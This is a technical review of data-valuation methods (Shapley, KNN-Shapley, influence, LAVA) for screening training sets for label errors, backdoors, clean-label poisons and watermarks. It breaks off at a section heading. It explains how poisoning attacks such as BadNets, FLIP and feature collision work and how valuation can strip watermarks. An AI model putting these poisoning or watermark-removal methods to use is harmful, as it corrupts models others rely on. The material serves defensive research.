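# Screening training data with data-valuation scores to find poisoned, mislabelled and watermarked points

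## What is being screened, and how a training point is scored

A supervised machine-learning model learns from a training set of inputs paired with labels, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam". Data valuation methods give each of these training points a number, its data value, for how much it contributes to the finished model's performance. One early purpose was to divide payments among the people who supplied the data. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe a market they were building with a large American hospital, in which patients submit medical records, analysts pay to train models on them, and the money must be divided fairly among the patients.

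Data-valuation scores rank training points from most to least useful, so they can also serve as a filter. The person training the model scores the data, inspects the suspicious end of the ranking, removes or corrects points there, and then trains the final model. Such a filter is useful because, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, developers now gather much of their training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where anyone can post material for them to collect.

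### Five kinds of suspect point

The most ordinary target of screening is a random label error, such as a photograph of a dog that a hurried annotator marked "cat". These errors are unintentional and make the model somewhat less accurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that they occur even in well-known and carefully curated datasets.

A backdoor is behaviour deliberately planted through the training data that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the classic attack, the attacker adds a small square to a few training images and changes their labels to a target class, such as "stop sign". *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack can succeed almost every time while barely changing accuracy on normal images. It is called a dirty-label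 attack because the altered images carry wrong labels.

Some dirty-label backdoors do not need the square in the training set. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) study FLIP, an attack that changes only labels, so each poisoned point looks like an ordinary label error to a human inspector. The attacker trains models on conventionally backdoored data, then searches for label changes that make a new model follow the same training path. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, flipping 1,500 labels (3%) made the trained network classify 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer.

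Clean-label poisons keep a plausible label, so checking labels by eye turns up nothing. Goldblum and colleagues give a text example. An attacker sends spam stuffed with words from legitimate email; the messages enter the training set with the label "spam", and the filter learns to distrust the legitimate words. For images the standard method is feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants one particular photograph of a fish, $x_t$, to come out as "dog". Starting from an ordinary dog picture $x_b$, the attacker solves

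$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

where $f$ is a feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. The first term pulls the poison $x_p$ towards the fish in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to the original dog, with $\beta$ setting the balance. A person sees a dog labelled "dog", while a model with similar features sees something next to the fish and learns to label that neighbourhood "dog". Clean-label backdoors exist too, since the term refers to the labels and a backdoor is defined by its trigger. Feature collision as described here needs no trigger at all: the attacker never touches the fish photograph.

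The last two kinds are watermarks, which use much the same techniques to let someone later prove where a model or its data came from. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes both. A pattern-based watermark adds one pattern to many training images and gives them all the same label. For example, the contributor blends the word "TEST" into pictures labelled "automobile", then checks whether a suspect model classifies other pictures containing the word as "automobile". The mechanism is the same as in a dirty-label backdoor. An instance-based watermark is a set of unusual images, such as abstract art, each with an assigned label. The owner verifies it by feeding the same images to the model and checking for the assigned labels. With watermarks, the person screening the data may be the attacker, and Wu and colleagues call the use of data values to remove watermarks a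 new type of attack.

### Scoring by performance: leave-one-out and Shapley values

Every data value starts from a utility function, which maps a subset of the training data to a performance score. Jia and colleagues write it as $U(S) = U_m(A(S))$, where the learning algorithm $A$ trains a model on the subset $S$ and the measure $U_m$ scores that model, for example by its accuracy on a validation set. The validation set consists of held-out points that the defender usually assumes are clean. A data value therefore depends on the algorithm, the measure and the validation set.

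The simplest score is the leave-one-out value. For a point $z$ in the full training set $D$,

$$v_{\text{loo}}(z) = U(D) - U(D \setminus \{z\})$$

The score of a training point $z$ is the model's performance when trained on all the data minus its performance when trained without $z$. A negative score means that the model did better without the point. Scoring $N$ points this way takes $N+1$ training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that randomness in modern training makes it hard to separate the effect of one deletion from ordinary variation between runs, so an accurate estimate requires repeating each training run many times.

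Redundancy is also a problem for leave-one-out scores. Suppose a training set consists of two identical points, either of which alone gives a model with 80% accuracy, and the utility of no data is zero. Removing one point doesn't change the accuracy, so both have a leave-one-out value of zero, even though all of the model's utility comes from them. Two copies of a harmful point escape detection in the same way, because the second still does the damage when the first is removed. This matters in practice because attackers plant points in batches.

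The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. It averages a point's marginal contribution over all subsets of the other points:

$$v_{\text{shap}}(z) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}} \bigl( U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S) \bigr)$$

The binomial term gives every subset size the same total weight. Jia and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading, in which the points arrive in random order and each point's value is the change it makes when it joins those already there, averaged over all possible orders. In the two-point example, each point arrives first in half the orders, where it adds 0.8, and second in the other half, where it adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4.

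Those two values add up to 0.8, the utility of the whole set, and Jia and colleagues list this among the properties that single out the Shapley value. Another is additivity: if a utility is the sum of several utilities, a point's value is the sum of its values under each. Computing the Shapley value exactly requires a trained model for each of the $2^N$ subsets. Sampling random orders reduces the work, but Wu and colleagues found that the sampling methods of the time could handle only about a thousand points with simple models. Much of the screening literature therefore uses KNN-Shapley, the exact Shapley value for a nearest-neighbour classifier that stands in for the real model. This classifier labels an input according to the most similar training points.

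### Scoring by effect on one output: influence and self-influence

Influence is an estimate of how a training point $z$ changes the model's loss, its degree of error, on one given output $z'$. The best-known version, the influence function, is

$$I(z, z') = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. The gradient at a point determines the direction in which training on that point would move the parameters. The influence is positive if training on $z$ moves them in a direction that also reduces the loss on $z'$. The formula estimates, without retraining, the leave-one-out value of $z$ when the utility is minus the loss on $z'$. Value and influence are therefore closely related. The main difference in screening is that value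 measures a point's effect on general performance, while influence measures its effect on a single output.

The derivation assumes a convex loss and a model trained all the way to its minimum, and Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that deep networks generally violate both conditions. An alternative, TracIn, uses copies of the model saved at several moments $t$ during training. In its practical form it is

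$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z, z') = \sum_{t} \eta_t \, \nabla L_t(z)^{\top} \nabla L_t(z')$$

with $\eta_t$ the learning rate, or step size, at that moment. It needs neither the Hessian nor convergence. Both methods share a weakness, though. Gradients differ in length by orders of magnitude, and points that the model gets wrong tend to have long ones, so these points can appear influential on every output. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a remedy that divides each gradient by its length and keeps only the direction.

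Self-influence is the influence of a point on the model's loss on that same point, $I(z, z)$, so it needs no validation set. Under TracIn it reduces to $\sum_t \eta_t \|\nabla L_t(z)\|^2$, the point's squared gradient length added up over training. A high score means that the model gets the point right largely because it trained on it, and that other training points give little support for its label. This is why self-influence is also commonly called memorisation. The dog marked "cat" is likely to score high, but so is a rare picture with a correct label.

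### The screening procedure

After choosing a scoring rule, the defender picks a validation set and scores every training point on every validation point. This gives a matrix with one row per training point and one column per validation point. The defender then aggregates each row into a single score, usually by taking the sum or mean. For Shapley values, additivity makes this the exact value for the validation set as a whole. For one kind of watermark, Wu and colleagues take the row's maximum instead. The defender ranks the training points by aggregated score and sets a removal budget, which is the number or share of points at the suspicious end that the filter will flag. The defender then inspects or deletes those points and trains the final model on the rest.

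Each of these choices can change the result. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) kept the training data fixed and added random noise to the features of the validation points. Across synthetic data and six real datasets, the KNN-Shapley values of the training points shrank towards zero and fewer of them stayed positive. Noise changes which training points are nearest to each validation point, and for validation points near a class boundary the positive and negative contributions then tend to cancel. The experiments measured the spread and sign of the values, not how well they detect planted errors. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of a rule such as "delete everything below zero", since the number of points it deletes depends partly on how noisy the validation set is.

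The detection rate also depends on how points are selected once they have been scored. Dey and Islam distinguish a fixed threshold, a fixed number of points from the whole ranking, and a fixed fraction within each class. They tested SPECTRE, a defence that looks for statistical outliers separately inside each class, on a FLIP attack that made a model classify dogs as cats. Selecting the 2,728 most suspicious images overall caught 23.3% of the flipped labels. With the same scores, selecting that many images from the one class that held nearly all the flipped labels caught 80.5%. A defender would not normally know which class to search and so should not expect to catch 80.5% in practice, but the difference shows that a poor selection rule can hide how well the scores detect flipped labels.

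Inspection takes time, but a reviewer who finds a dog marked "cat" can correct the label and keep the picture. Automatic deletion takes little labour and throws out every clean point that ranks badly.

### Low value and high influence

The field uses two signals that are easily confused: low value, which means a point does not help on normal data, and high influence, which means it strongly drives one particular output. Random label errors should have negative values, because their labels contradict those of similar images and so push validation predictions the wrong way. Wu and colleagues argue that watermarks should also score low, because they contribute little to predicting normal validation data. However, an abstract watermark image resembles no validation point, so its value should be close to zero rather than clearly negative, and a large dataset also contains many clean, redundant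 points with values near zero.

Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that the malicious points in a backdoor or targeted poisoning attack must be influential to achieve the attacker's goal, so defence reduces to finding abnormally influential points. But a backdoor image has a large effect on inputs that carry the trigger, and a clean validation set contains none, so influence measured on that set can miss it. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report that a coherent group of training points usually has more influence than the sum of its members' separate scores, so a few hundred poisons can have a large combined effect while each looks unremarkable.

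| Suspect point | Low value on clean validation data? | High influence on |
|---|---|---|
| Random label error | Yes, often below zero | Itself |
| Dirty-label backdoor | Yes, if the image still resembles its true class | Inputs with the trigger |
| Clean-label poison | Only in some feature spaces | The targeted input |
| Pattern-based watermark | As for a dirty-label backdoor | Inputs with the pattern |
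| Instance-based watermark | Probably near zero | Itself, since the owner tests with the same image |

These are expectations based on the definitions, and the clean-label row is the least certain. If the defender's features resemble the attacker's, the doctored dog lies among fish and looks like a label error. *LAVA* (2023) uses this effect in a valuation method that does not depend on a particular learning algorithm, and reports that poisoned frog images lay further from the other frogs because features of another class had been mixed into them. If the defender's features are unrelated to the attacker's, a poisoned image may look like any other member of its class. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a broader survey, concludes that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks, whose samples look statistically benign.

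### What "before training" means

Screening happens before the final model is trained, but it may require training other models first. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) sorts attribution methods into four families: influence functions, marginal contributions such as the Shapley value, methods that follow the course of training, and approximations through auxiliary models. Influence functions and TracIn need gradients, so they require a pilot model already trained on the suspect data. Exact leave-one-out and Shapley values require a great many pilot models. KNN-Shapley can work without a pilot model. It needs only an embedding, the list of features that some other network produces for each input. Wu and colleagues take their embeddings from an image classifier trained on a different dataset.

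Dey and Islam tested how much this matters for FLIP, using a simple check that counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours carry a different label. The check uses the same information as KNN-Shapley, the labels of similar points, but does not compute a Shapley value. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad point looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. On the dog-to-cat attack, the check scored 0.546 with features from a pilot model trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without those labels. The pilot model's architecture scored 0.995 when trained on clean labels, so the pilot model's features were poor because it had learned to fit the false labels. Its loss on each image did better than its features, at 0.757, but catching 90% of the flipped labels that way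 meant deleting 29,393 clean images.

An outside embedding is not always better. Activation clustering, a defence that ignores labels and looks for a separate cluster inside a class, scored 0.903 within the target class on the poisoned model's features but only 0.122 on DINOv2's. The cluster forms when a model learns the trigger, and only the poisoned model had learned it. An outside embedding must also be trustworthy, and Abbasi and colleagues describe attackers who publish pre-trained encoders that contain backdoors. Dey and Islam's comparison covers one dataset and one family of attack, though the clean-label control makes their explanation hard to dismiss.

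### Measuring whether the filter worked

Detection rate, or recall, is the share of all bad points that fall inside the removal budget. Precision is the share of flagged points that are bad. Suppose a training set has 50,000 points, 500 of them bad, and a budget of 5,000 catches 400 of the bad ones. Recall is 400 out of 500, or 80%, and precision is 400 out of 5,000, or 8%. With this budget, a perfect ranking would reach a precision of only 10%, and a random choice would average 1%. A precision of 8% may be good enough for a team of reviewers, who would find one bad point in every twelve or thirteen they examine, but automatic deletion would remove 4,600 clean points.

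The meaning of metric names needs checking in each paper. *LAVA* defines "detection rate" as the percentage of removed points that are truly bad, which is precision. But one of its main results is about recall: the first 20% of points removed contain at least 80% of the poisoned data.

For attacks there is a further measure. Attack success rate is how often the trained model does what the attacker wanted when the trigger or target input appears. For a backdoor with trigger function $T$ and target label $y_{\text{tgt}}$, Abbasi and colleagues write it as

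$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_x\bigl(f(T(x)) = y_{\text{tgt}}\bigr)$$

where $f$ is now the trained model and $x$ a test input. It belongs beside clean accuracy, the share of normal test inputs the model gets right, since a filter could defeat any backdoor by deleting most of the data. Nor is its floor always zero. In Dey and Islam's experiments a model trained on entirely clean labels still sent 6.1% of triggered dogs to "cat", through ordinary confusion between the two animals.

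An attack can also succeed despite high recall. In the worked example, 80% recall leaves 100 bad points in the training set, and the recall figure doesn't show whether they are enough to keep a backdoor working. Rankings with similar AUROC can lead to very different attack success rates. For the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam removed 2,728 images according to each of two rankings. One came from Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, and the other from comparing each image with the average features of every class. Confident Learning had the slightly higher AUROC, 0.959 against 0.951, but the model trained on the remaining images had an attack success rate of 67.3%, against 25.7% with the other ranking.

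## What the mathematics predicts about bad points

For most scoring rules, only experiments can show how well the ranking separates bad points from clean ones. KNN-Shapley is simple enough that a short calculation gives much of the answer.

### The KNN-Shapley recursion

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found a shortcut that gives exact Shapley values for nearest-neighbour classifiers without going through every subset. Take one validation point and sort the $N$ training points by their distance from it, so that point 1 is the nearest. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the label of point $i$ matches the validation label, and 0 if it does not. The utility of a subset $S$ is the share of correct votes among its $K$ nearest members:

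$$U(S) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)} m_{(k)}$$

where $m_{(k)}$ belongs to the $k$th nearest member of $S$.

The shortcut comes from comparing two neighbours in the ranking, $i$ and $i+1$. Suppose one of them is about to join a subset $S$ of the other points. If $S$ already holds $K$ points nearer than both, the newcomer gets no vote, and it makes no difference which of the two joins. Otherwise the newcomer votes, and choosing $i$ over $i+1$ changes the utility by $(m_i - m_{i+1})/K$. Because the Shapley value weights all subset sizes equally, the number of nearer points in $S$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $i-1$, so it is below $K$ with probability $\min(K,i)/i$. This gives

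$$s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{K} \cdot \frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

The recursion starts from the farthest point, which votes only when $S$ has fewer than $K$ members. If there are at least $K$ training points, this happens at $K$ of the $N$ possible sizes of $S$. The point adds $m_N/K$ at each of these sizes, so $s_N = m_N/N$.

For example, suppose $K=2$ and there are four training points, of which only the second and third have the same label as the validation point. The calculation starts at the farthest point and works inwards.

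| Point | Label matches? | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (farthest) | No | $0/4$ | $0$ |
| 3 | Yes | $0 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}$ | $\frac{1}{3}$ |
| 2 | Yes | $\frac{1}{3} + 0$ | $\frac{1}{3}$ |
| 1 (nearest) | No | $\frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot 1$ | $-\frac{1}{6}$ |

The values sum to 1/2, the utility of the full set, because one of the two nearest points votes correctly. Points 1 and 4 both have labels that don't match the test point's, but only point 1 is near enough to take a vote from a point whose label does match.

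Unrolling the recursion shows the general pattern:

$$s_i = \frac{m_i}{\max(i,K)} \;-\; \sum_{j > \max(i,K)} \frac{m_j}{j(j-1)}$$

A point with a matching label always scores at least $1/N$, and a point with any other label never scores above zero. A point's rank limits how far its score can be from zero. With 50,000 training points and $K=5$, a non-matching nearest neighbour can score as low as about −0.2, while a non-matching point at rank 5,000 can score no lower than −0.0002.

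Jia and colleagues score a training point against a whole validation set by averaging its scores over the validation points. The formula explains why a dog labelled "cat" should have a negative average, since its scores are strongly negative on the dog validation images around it and only slightly positive on the distant cats. It also explains why abstract watermark images score near zero, which puts them far down every list.

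Suppose an attacker plants a batch of $b$ poisons with a non-matching label, and they fill the nearest $b$ places around a validation point. If $b$ is at least $K$ and all the other labels match, the formula gives each poison a score of $-(1/b - 1/N)$. For a batch of 100 that is about −0.01, a twentieth of the penalty for a lone mislabelled neighbour. The penalty is spread across the batch, so each poison is harder to pick out, but all of them still score below zero.

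*A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) points out that the utility function divides by $K$ even when the subset has fewer than $K$ members. With $K=2$, a single point with the right label therefore earns only 1/2, although a classifier with that one point would predict the right label with certainty. Wang and Jia divide by the actual number of voters instead, and give the empty set the accuracy of a random guess. In the four-point example with two classes, the values become −3/8, 7/24, 7/24 and −5/24. They now sum to zero because the full set does no better than a random guess, and the distant non-matching point has a clearly negative value. This version takes the same amount of computation and detected mislabelled points better on most of their datasets.

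### What the scores cost to compute

Apart from computing distances, most of the work in KNN-Shapley is sorting the training set once for each validation point. Each sort takes on the order of $N \log N$ steps and is enough to value all $N$ points. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to ten million points, and the exact one was up to a thousand times faster than sampling random orders. On a ten-million-image dataset, hashing similar images together to avoid a full sort made the calculation another 4.6 times faster but introduced a small error. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) avoids sorting by counting neighbours within a fixed distance, so it runs in linear time. According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), recent studies recommend KNN-Shapley as the most practical method for large datasets.

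Sampling Shapley values for the real model takes far more computation. Jia and colleagues give a standard bound on the number of random orders needed. If the utility is accuracy and there are 50,000 training points, estimating every value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 290,000 orders, or 14.5 billion training runs. An error of 0.01 would still be too large, because the values add up to at most 1 and so average at most 0.00002. The bound is for the worst case, and practical samplers stop much earlier, but their estimates for individual points can then be very noisy.

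According to Wu and colleagues, computing influence functions exactly for a model with $p$ parameters takes about $Np^2 + p^3$ operations, because of the Hessian, and the usual approximation takes about $Np$. They say even the approximation requires a lot of computation for large networks.

### Leave-one-out against Shapley

For the same nearest-neighbour classifier, Wu and colleagues derive the leave-one-out value:

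$$v_{\text{loo}}(z_i) = \frac{1}{K}\,(m_i - m_{K+1}) \quad \text{if } i \le K, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Removing a point has an effect only if it is one of the $K$ voting neighbours, in which case point $K+1$ replaces it. In the four-point example, the leave-one-out values are −1/2, 0, 0 and 0. The score identifies the harmful neighbour but gives zero to points 2 and 3, which are interchangeable. In the batch example, it gives every poisoned point exactly zero when the batch is larger than $K$.

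Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about how this difference affects ranking. They call a score order-preserving for two training points if the point with the higher score also adds more value, on average, to a randomly drawn dataset. For a single validation point, KNN-Shapley has this property for every pair of training points with different scores, while leave-one-out has it only when both points are among the $K$ nearest. The theorem assumes that newly drawn data has some chance of lying farther from the validation point than every training point, which is a mild condition for continuous features.

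With several validation points the guarantee is much narrower, because it covers only pairs that keep the same order on every one of them. A real cat and a dog mislabelled "cat" are such a pair. On cat validation images both labels match and the real cat is nearer, so it scores at least as high. On dog images neither label matches and the mislabelled dog is nearer, so it scores no higher. The theorem guarantees nothing about the mislabelled dog and a correctly labelled dog, because the mislabelled one scores higher on cat images and the correct one scores higher on dog images. The theorem therefore supports ranking points within each labelled class, as in the per-class selection that Dey and Islam tested, more firmly than ranking the whole dataset at once.

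Two further theorems deal with models that depend little on any single training point. A learning algorithm is differentially private if changing one training example barely alters the probabilities of the models it can produce. It is stable if removing one of $N$ examples changes the loss on any input by at most $C/N$, for some constant $C$. In both cases Wu and colleagues prove that the scores of different points move closer together as the dataset grows. For stable algorithms, the largest possible gaps between two points' scores are

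$$\text{leave-one-out: } \frac{C}{N-1} \qquad\qquad \text{Shapley: } \frac{C\,(1+\ln(N-1))}{N-1}$$

With 50,000 points, the upper limit for Shapley values is about twelve times the one for leave-one-out scores, because Shapley values also count a point's effect on small subsets, where any one point matters more. Shapley values could therefore separate good points from bad ones more clearly, but these upper limits don't prove that they do.

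The ranking results all concern a nearest-neighbour classifier, and an appendix to the same paper gives a reason not to apply them to other models. Wu and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 handwritten digits, some of them adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier), and validated it on 100 adversarial examples. They estimated the network's Shapley values with a slower method that has proven error limits, then compared them with KNN-Shapley values computed on the network's features. The rank correlation was 0.08, and it rose to 0.22 when they averaged the scores over groups of points with similar true values.

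The correlation of 0.08 comes from one small experiment with an unusual validation set, and errors in the "true" values would lower it. Even so, such a low correlation makes it hard to attribute KNN-Shapley's success at finding label errors to approximating the real model's Shapley values. A simpler explanation is that it checks each label against the labels of similar validation images.

### LAVA: scoring by distance between datasets

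*LAVA* measures how far the training set is from the validation set, without using model performance. It uses optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way of turning one distribution into another. Each of the $N$ training points is like a pile of earth of weight $1/N$, and each of the $M$ validation points is like a hole that holds $1/M$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of weight moved times distance, under a chosen measure of distance, when filling all the holes.

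The method has four steps. It first passes every image through a feature extractor. Next it needs a distance between labels, since "airplane" and "truck" have no natural one. It uses the Wasserstein distance between the features of all training images with one label and the features of all validation images with the other. Adding the two kinds of distance gives the cost of moving earth from a training point $(x_t, y_t)$ to a validation point $(x_v, y_v)$:

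$$\mathcal{C} = d(x_t, x_v) + c\, W_d\bigl(\mu_t(\cdot \mid y_t),\, \mu_v(\cdot \mid y_v)\bigr)$$

where $\mu_t(\cdot \mid y_t)$ is the distribution of training features under label $y_t$, $\mu_v$ is the same for validation data, and $c$ sets the weight of the label term. The third step solves the transport problem with this cost, and the result is the class-wise Wasserstein distance $W_{\mathcal{C}}$. A truck labelled "airplane" is expensive to move anywhere. The validation trucks have similar features but a distant label, and the validation airplanes have a near label but different features.

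The fourth step scores the individual points. Along with the distance, the solver returns a number $f_i^*$ for each training point, which acts as a price for placing earth there. *LAVA* compares it with the average price elsewhere:

$$\frac{\partial W_{\mathcal{C}}}{\partial \mu_t(z_i)} = f_i^* - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} f_j^*$$

This is the calibrated gradient, the rate at which the distance between the training and validation sets grows when point $i$ gains weight and all the others lose a little to keep the total at one. The data value is minus this gradient, so a point gets a low value if giving it more weight increases the distance.

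The justification is a bound on validation loss. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{validation loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + k\,\epsilon\, W_{\mathcal{C}} + 2kB\delta$$

Here $k$ limits how fast the loss changes with its inputs, $\epsilon$ limits how fast the model's output changes with the features, $B$ limits the size of the outputs and labels, and $\delta$ limits how often the two datasets give different labels to nearby points. If a model fits its training data well and $\delta$ is small, a short distance between the datasets guarantees a low validation loss.

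The method doesn't require training a target model, because the bound holds for any model that meets the smoothness condition. The experiments do train a feature extractor from scratch on 10,000 validation images. It isn't trained on the suspect data, so it can't learn the false labels that spoiled the pilot model's features in Dey and Islam's tests. But the method then needs a validation set that is clean and large enough to learn features from.

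The bound is less informative about attacks than about label errors. It limits the average loss on normal data, which a well-made backdoor leaves almost unchanged. A backdoored network also changes its answer when a small square appears in an image, and such abrupt changes make $\epsilon$ large and the bound loose. *LAVA* reports good results against both backdoors and label errors, but its success against backdoors must come from the transport cost of the poisoned images rather than from the bound. *LAVA* acknowledges that poisons designed to resemble clean data could defeat the method.

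The calculation relies on two approximations. The gradient predicts the change in distance exactly only while a point's weight changes by about 5% to 25%, whereas deleting the point removes all of its weight. In the paper's two plotted examples, the prediction stayed close beyond that range. The exact transport problem is also too slow to solve for large datasets because its running time grows as the cube of $MN$, so *LAVA* solves a smoothed version in almost linear time. A theorem in the paper gives a correction that recovers the exact difference between any two points' values, but *LAVA* treats the correction as negligible and omits it from the experiments.

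### When Shapley values cannot guide selection

All of these scores reduce a complicated utility function to one number per point. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider using only the Shapley values to decide which of two subsets would train the better model. They prove that, with no restrictions on the utility function, no decision rule has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing. This is because $n$ points have $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets, each with its own utility, and very different sets of utilities can produce the same $n$ Shapley values.

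In one example, there are three data owners and the test covers three equally common kinds of data, A, B and C. In the first case, each owner has a different kind, so any two owners together reach a utility of 2/3. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both have A and B, and owner 3 has C. Owners 1 and 2 together still reach 2/3, but owners 1 and 3 reach 1. All three owners have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so a buyer can't tell from the values which pair to buy. The result also applies to leave-one-out values.

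The theorem is about choosing the best subset, and screening for bad points can be easier. Wang and colleagues prove that if swapping a bad point for a clean one never lowers the utility, whatever other points are present, then keeping the points with the highest Shapley values is optimal when the number kept equals the number of clean points. Their experiments with logistic regression fit this. On clean datasets, choosing by Shapley value was about as good as choosing at random. After they flipped many of the labels, choosing by Shapley value matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

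The condition is demanding if taken literally. Under the nearest-neighbour utility, a dog image mislabelled "cat" can receive a higher value than a correctly labelled one if there is no other training data and most validation images are cats. Such exceptions probably matter little for ordinary label errors. For clean-label poisons, the condition may fail altogether, because a doctored frog image still mostly shows a frog, and the model may learn more about frogs from it than from a redundant clean image.

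Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) replied directly to this work in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* They attribute the problem to summing scores over validation points. For a single validation point, a given training point usually either never hurts or never helps, whatever other data is present. They prove that when this holds exactly, the sum of a subset's Shapley values predicts with high probability whether the model gets that validation point right. In one of their examples, with 400 points chosen from 2,000, the chance of error is at most 0.36%. Summing scores over the whole validation set hides which validation points a training point helps, so a selection rule may keep choosing data for cases the model already handles.

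NASH keeps a separate score for each validation point and applies a curve that flattens out, so further help on that point counts for less and less. It chose better training sets than plain Data Shapley throughout the tests, including those with added label noise. The NASH paper attributes Data Shapley's success with corrupted data to the fact that such data harms nearly every validation point, so summing the scores loses little. By the same reasoning, summing should work badly for training points that affect only a few validation points. The experiments include no backdoors or watermarks.

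*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) relates the problem to redundancy, which it measures by a utility function's curvature:

$$c = 1 - \min_i \frac{U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\})}{U(\{i\})}$$

Curvature is 0 if every point adds as much to the full dataset as it does alone, and 1 if some point adds nothing to the full dataset, as with two identical points that each give 80% accuracy alone. Tian and colleagues cite the paper's finding that Data Shapley selects well when curvature is low. But curvature is defined only for utilities that never fall when data is added, so it describes redundancy among useful points and doesn't cover harmful ones.

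### A trigger can look like an ordinary feature

Backdoors raise a more basic difficulty, because Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can pick out backdoored examples without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered collection tended to classify other images as cats if they contained a hat. But the same pictures could appear in a dataset nobody had attacked, because some owners photograph their cats in hats. A scoring rule that takes only the data as input must give both datasets the same scores.

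Some triggers exist without an attacker planting them. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an image makes ordinary ImageNet models classify it as a tennis ball, and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found small patches that work as triggers in publicly available models trained on clean data.

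The argument rules out a universal detector, but a defender can still make progress by assuming something about the data. For example, it is reasonable to assume that genuine photographs do not share the same coloured square in one corner. A feature that lets anyone steer a model is also a weakness worth knowing about, even if it occurs naturally.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions, such as that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples form a separate cluster. Scores based on clean validation data generally belong with the defences that assume poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean inputs. Individual scores rest on more specific assumptions, which their users seldom state.

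| Score | What must be true of a bad point | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | It does harm that no other point would do in its place | Poisons planted in batches |
| Shapley value | A clean point in its place would be at least as useful | Clean-label poisons that also teach the model something |
| KNN-Shapley | It lies close to validation points with a different label | Images unlike any validation point; poisons whose features fit their label |
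| *LAVA* | It is costly to match with validation data | Poisons made to resemble clean data |
| Influence on clean validation data | It affects the outputs under examination | Backdoors, whose trigger is absent |
| Self-influence | Other training points give its label little support | Batches with a shared trigger, which support one another |

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. Any working backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because the trigger has no effect on the output of a model trained with none of them but controls the output of a model trained with all of them.

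The method estimates a feature's strength by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear formula that predicts the output on each example from which training points were included. It then looks for a group of training points that strongly affect one another. If the trigger is stronger than every other equally common feature by a wide enough margin, and the linear formula is accurate enough, the best such group is exactly the set of examples containing the trigger. Finding the best group is computationally intractable in general, so the working algorithm uses a local search that the guarantee does not cover.

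On eight CIFAR-10 backdoors, some dirty-label and some clean-label, the algorithm's scores separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. Removing the most suspicious 10% of images (20% in one case) brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of accuracy on normal images. It also lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

The case that needed the larger removal also showed a weakness in the assumption. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so a random half of the data still contained enough poisoned images for the model to learn the trigger completely. Adding one more therefore changed nothing, and the measured strength fell to about zero. Training on random 30% subsets restored the signal, but a defender would not know in advance which subset size to use. The method needs no clean validation set, but each of the eight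 tests required training 100,000 models.

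## Experiments on mislabelled data

In theory, data-valuation scores should work best on random label errors, which are also the easiest bad points to test. An experimenter takes a dataset, assumes that its labels are correct, and changes a known share of them at random. The scoring method then ranks all the training points without information about which labels changed. The experimenter can then calculate what share of the changed labels would be caught by removing any given number of the lowest-ranked points.

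Papers usually plot the share of errors found against the share of the data inspected. A random ranking gives a straight diagonal, because inspecting 30% of the data finds 30% of the errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect ranking puts them all in the first 10%.

### How many planted errors the scores find

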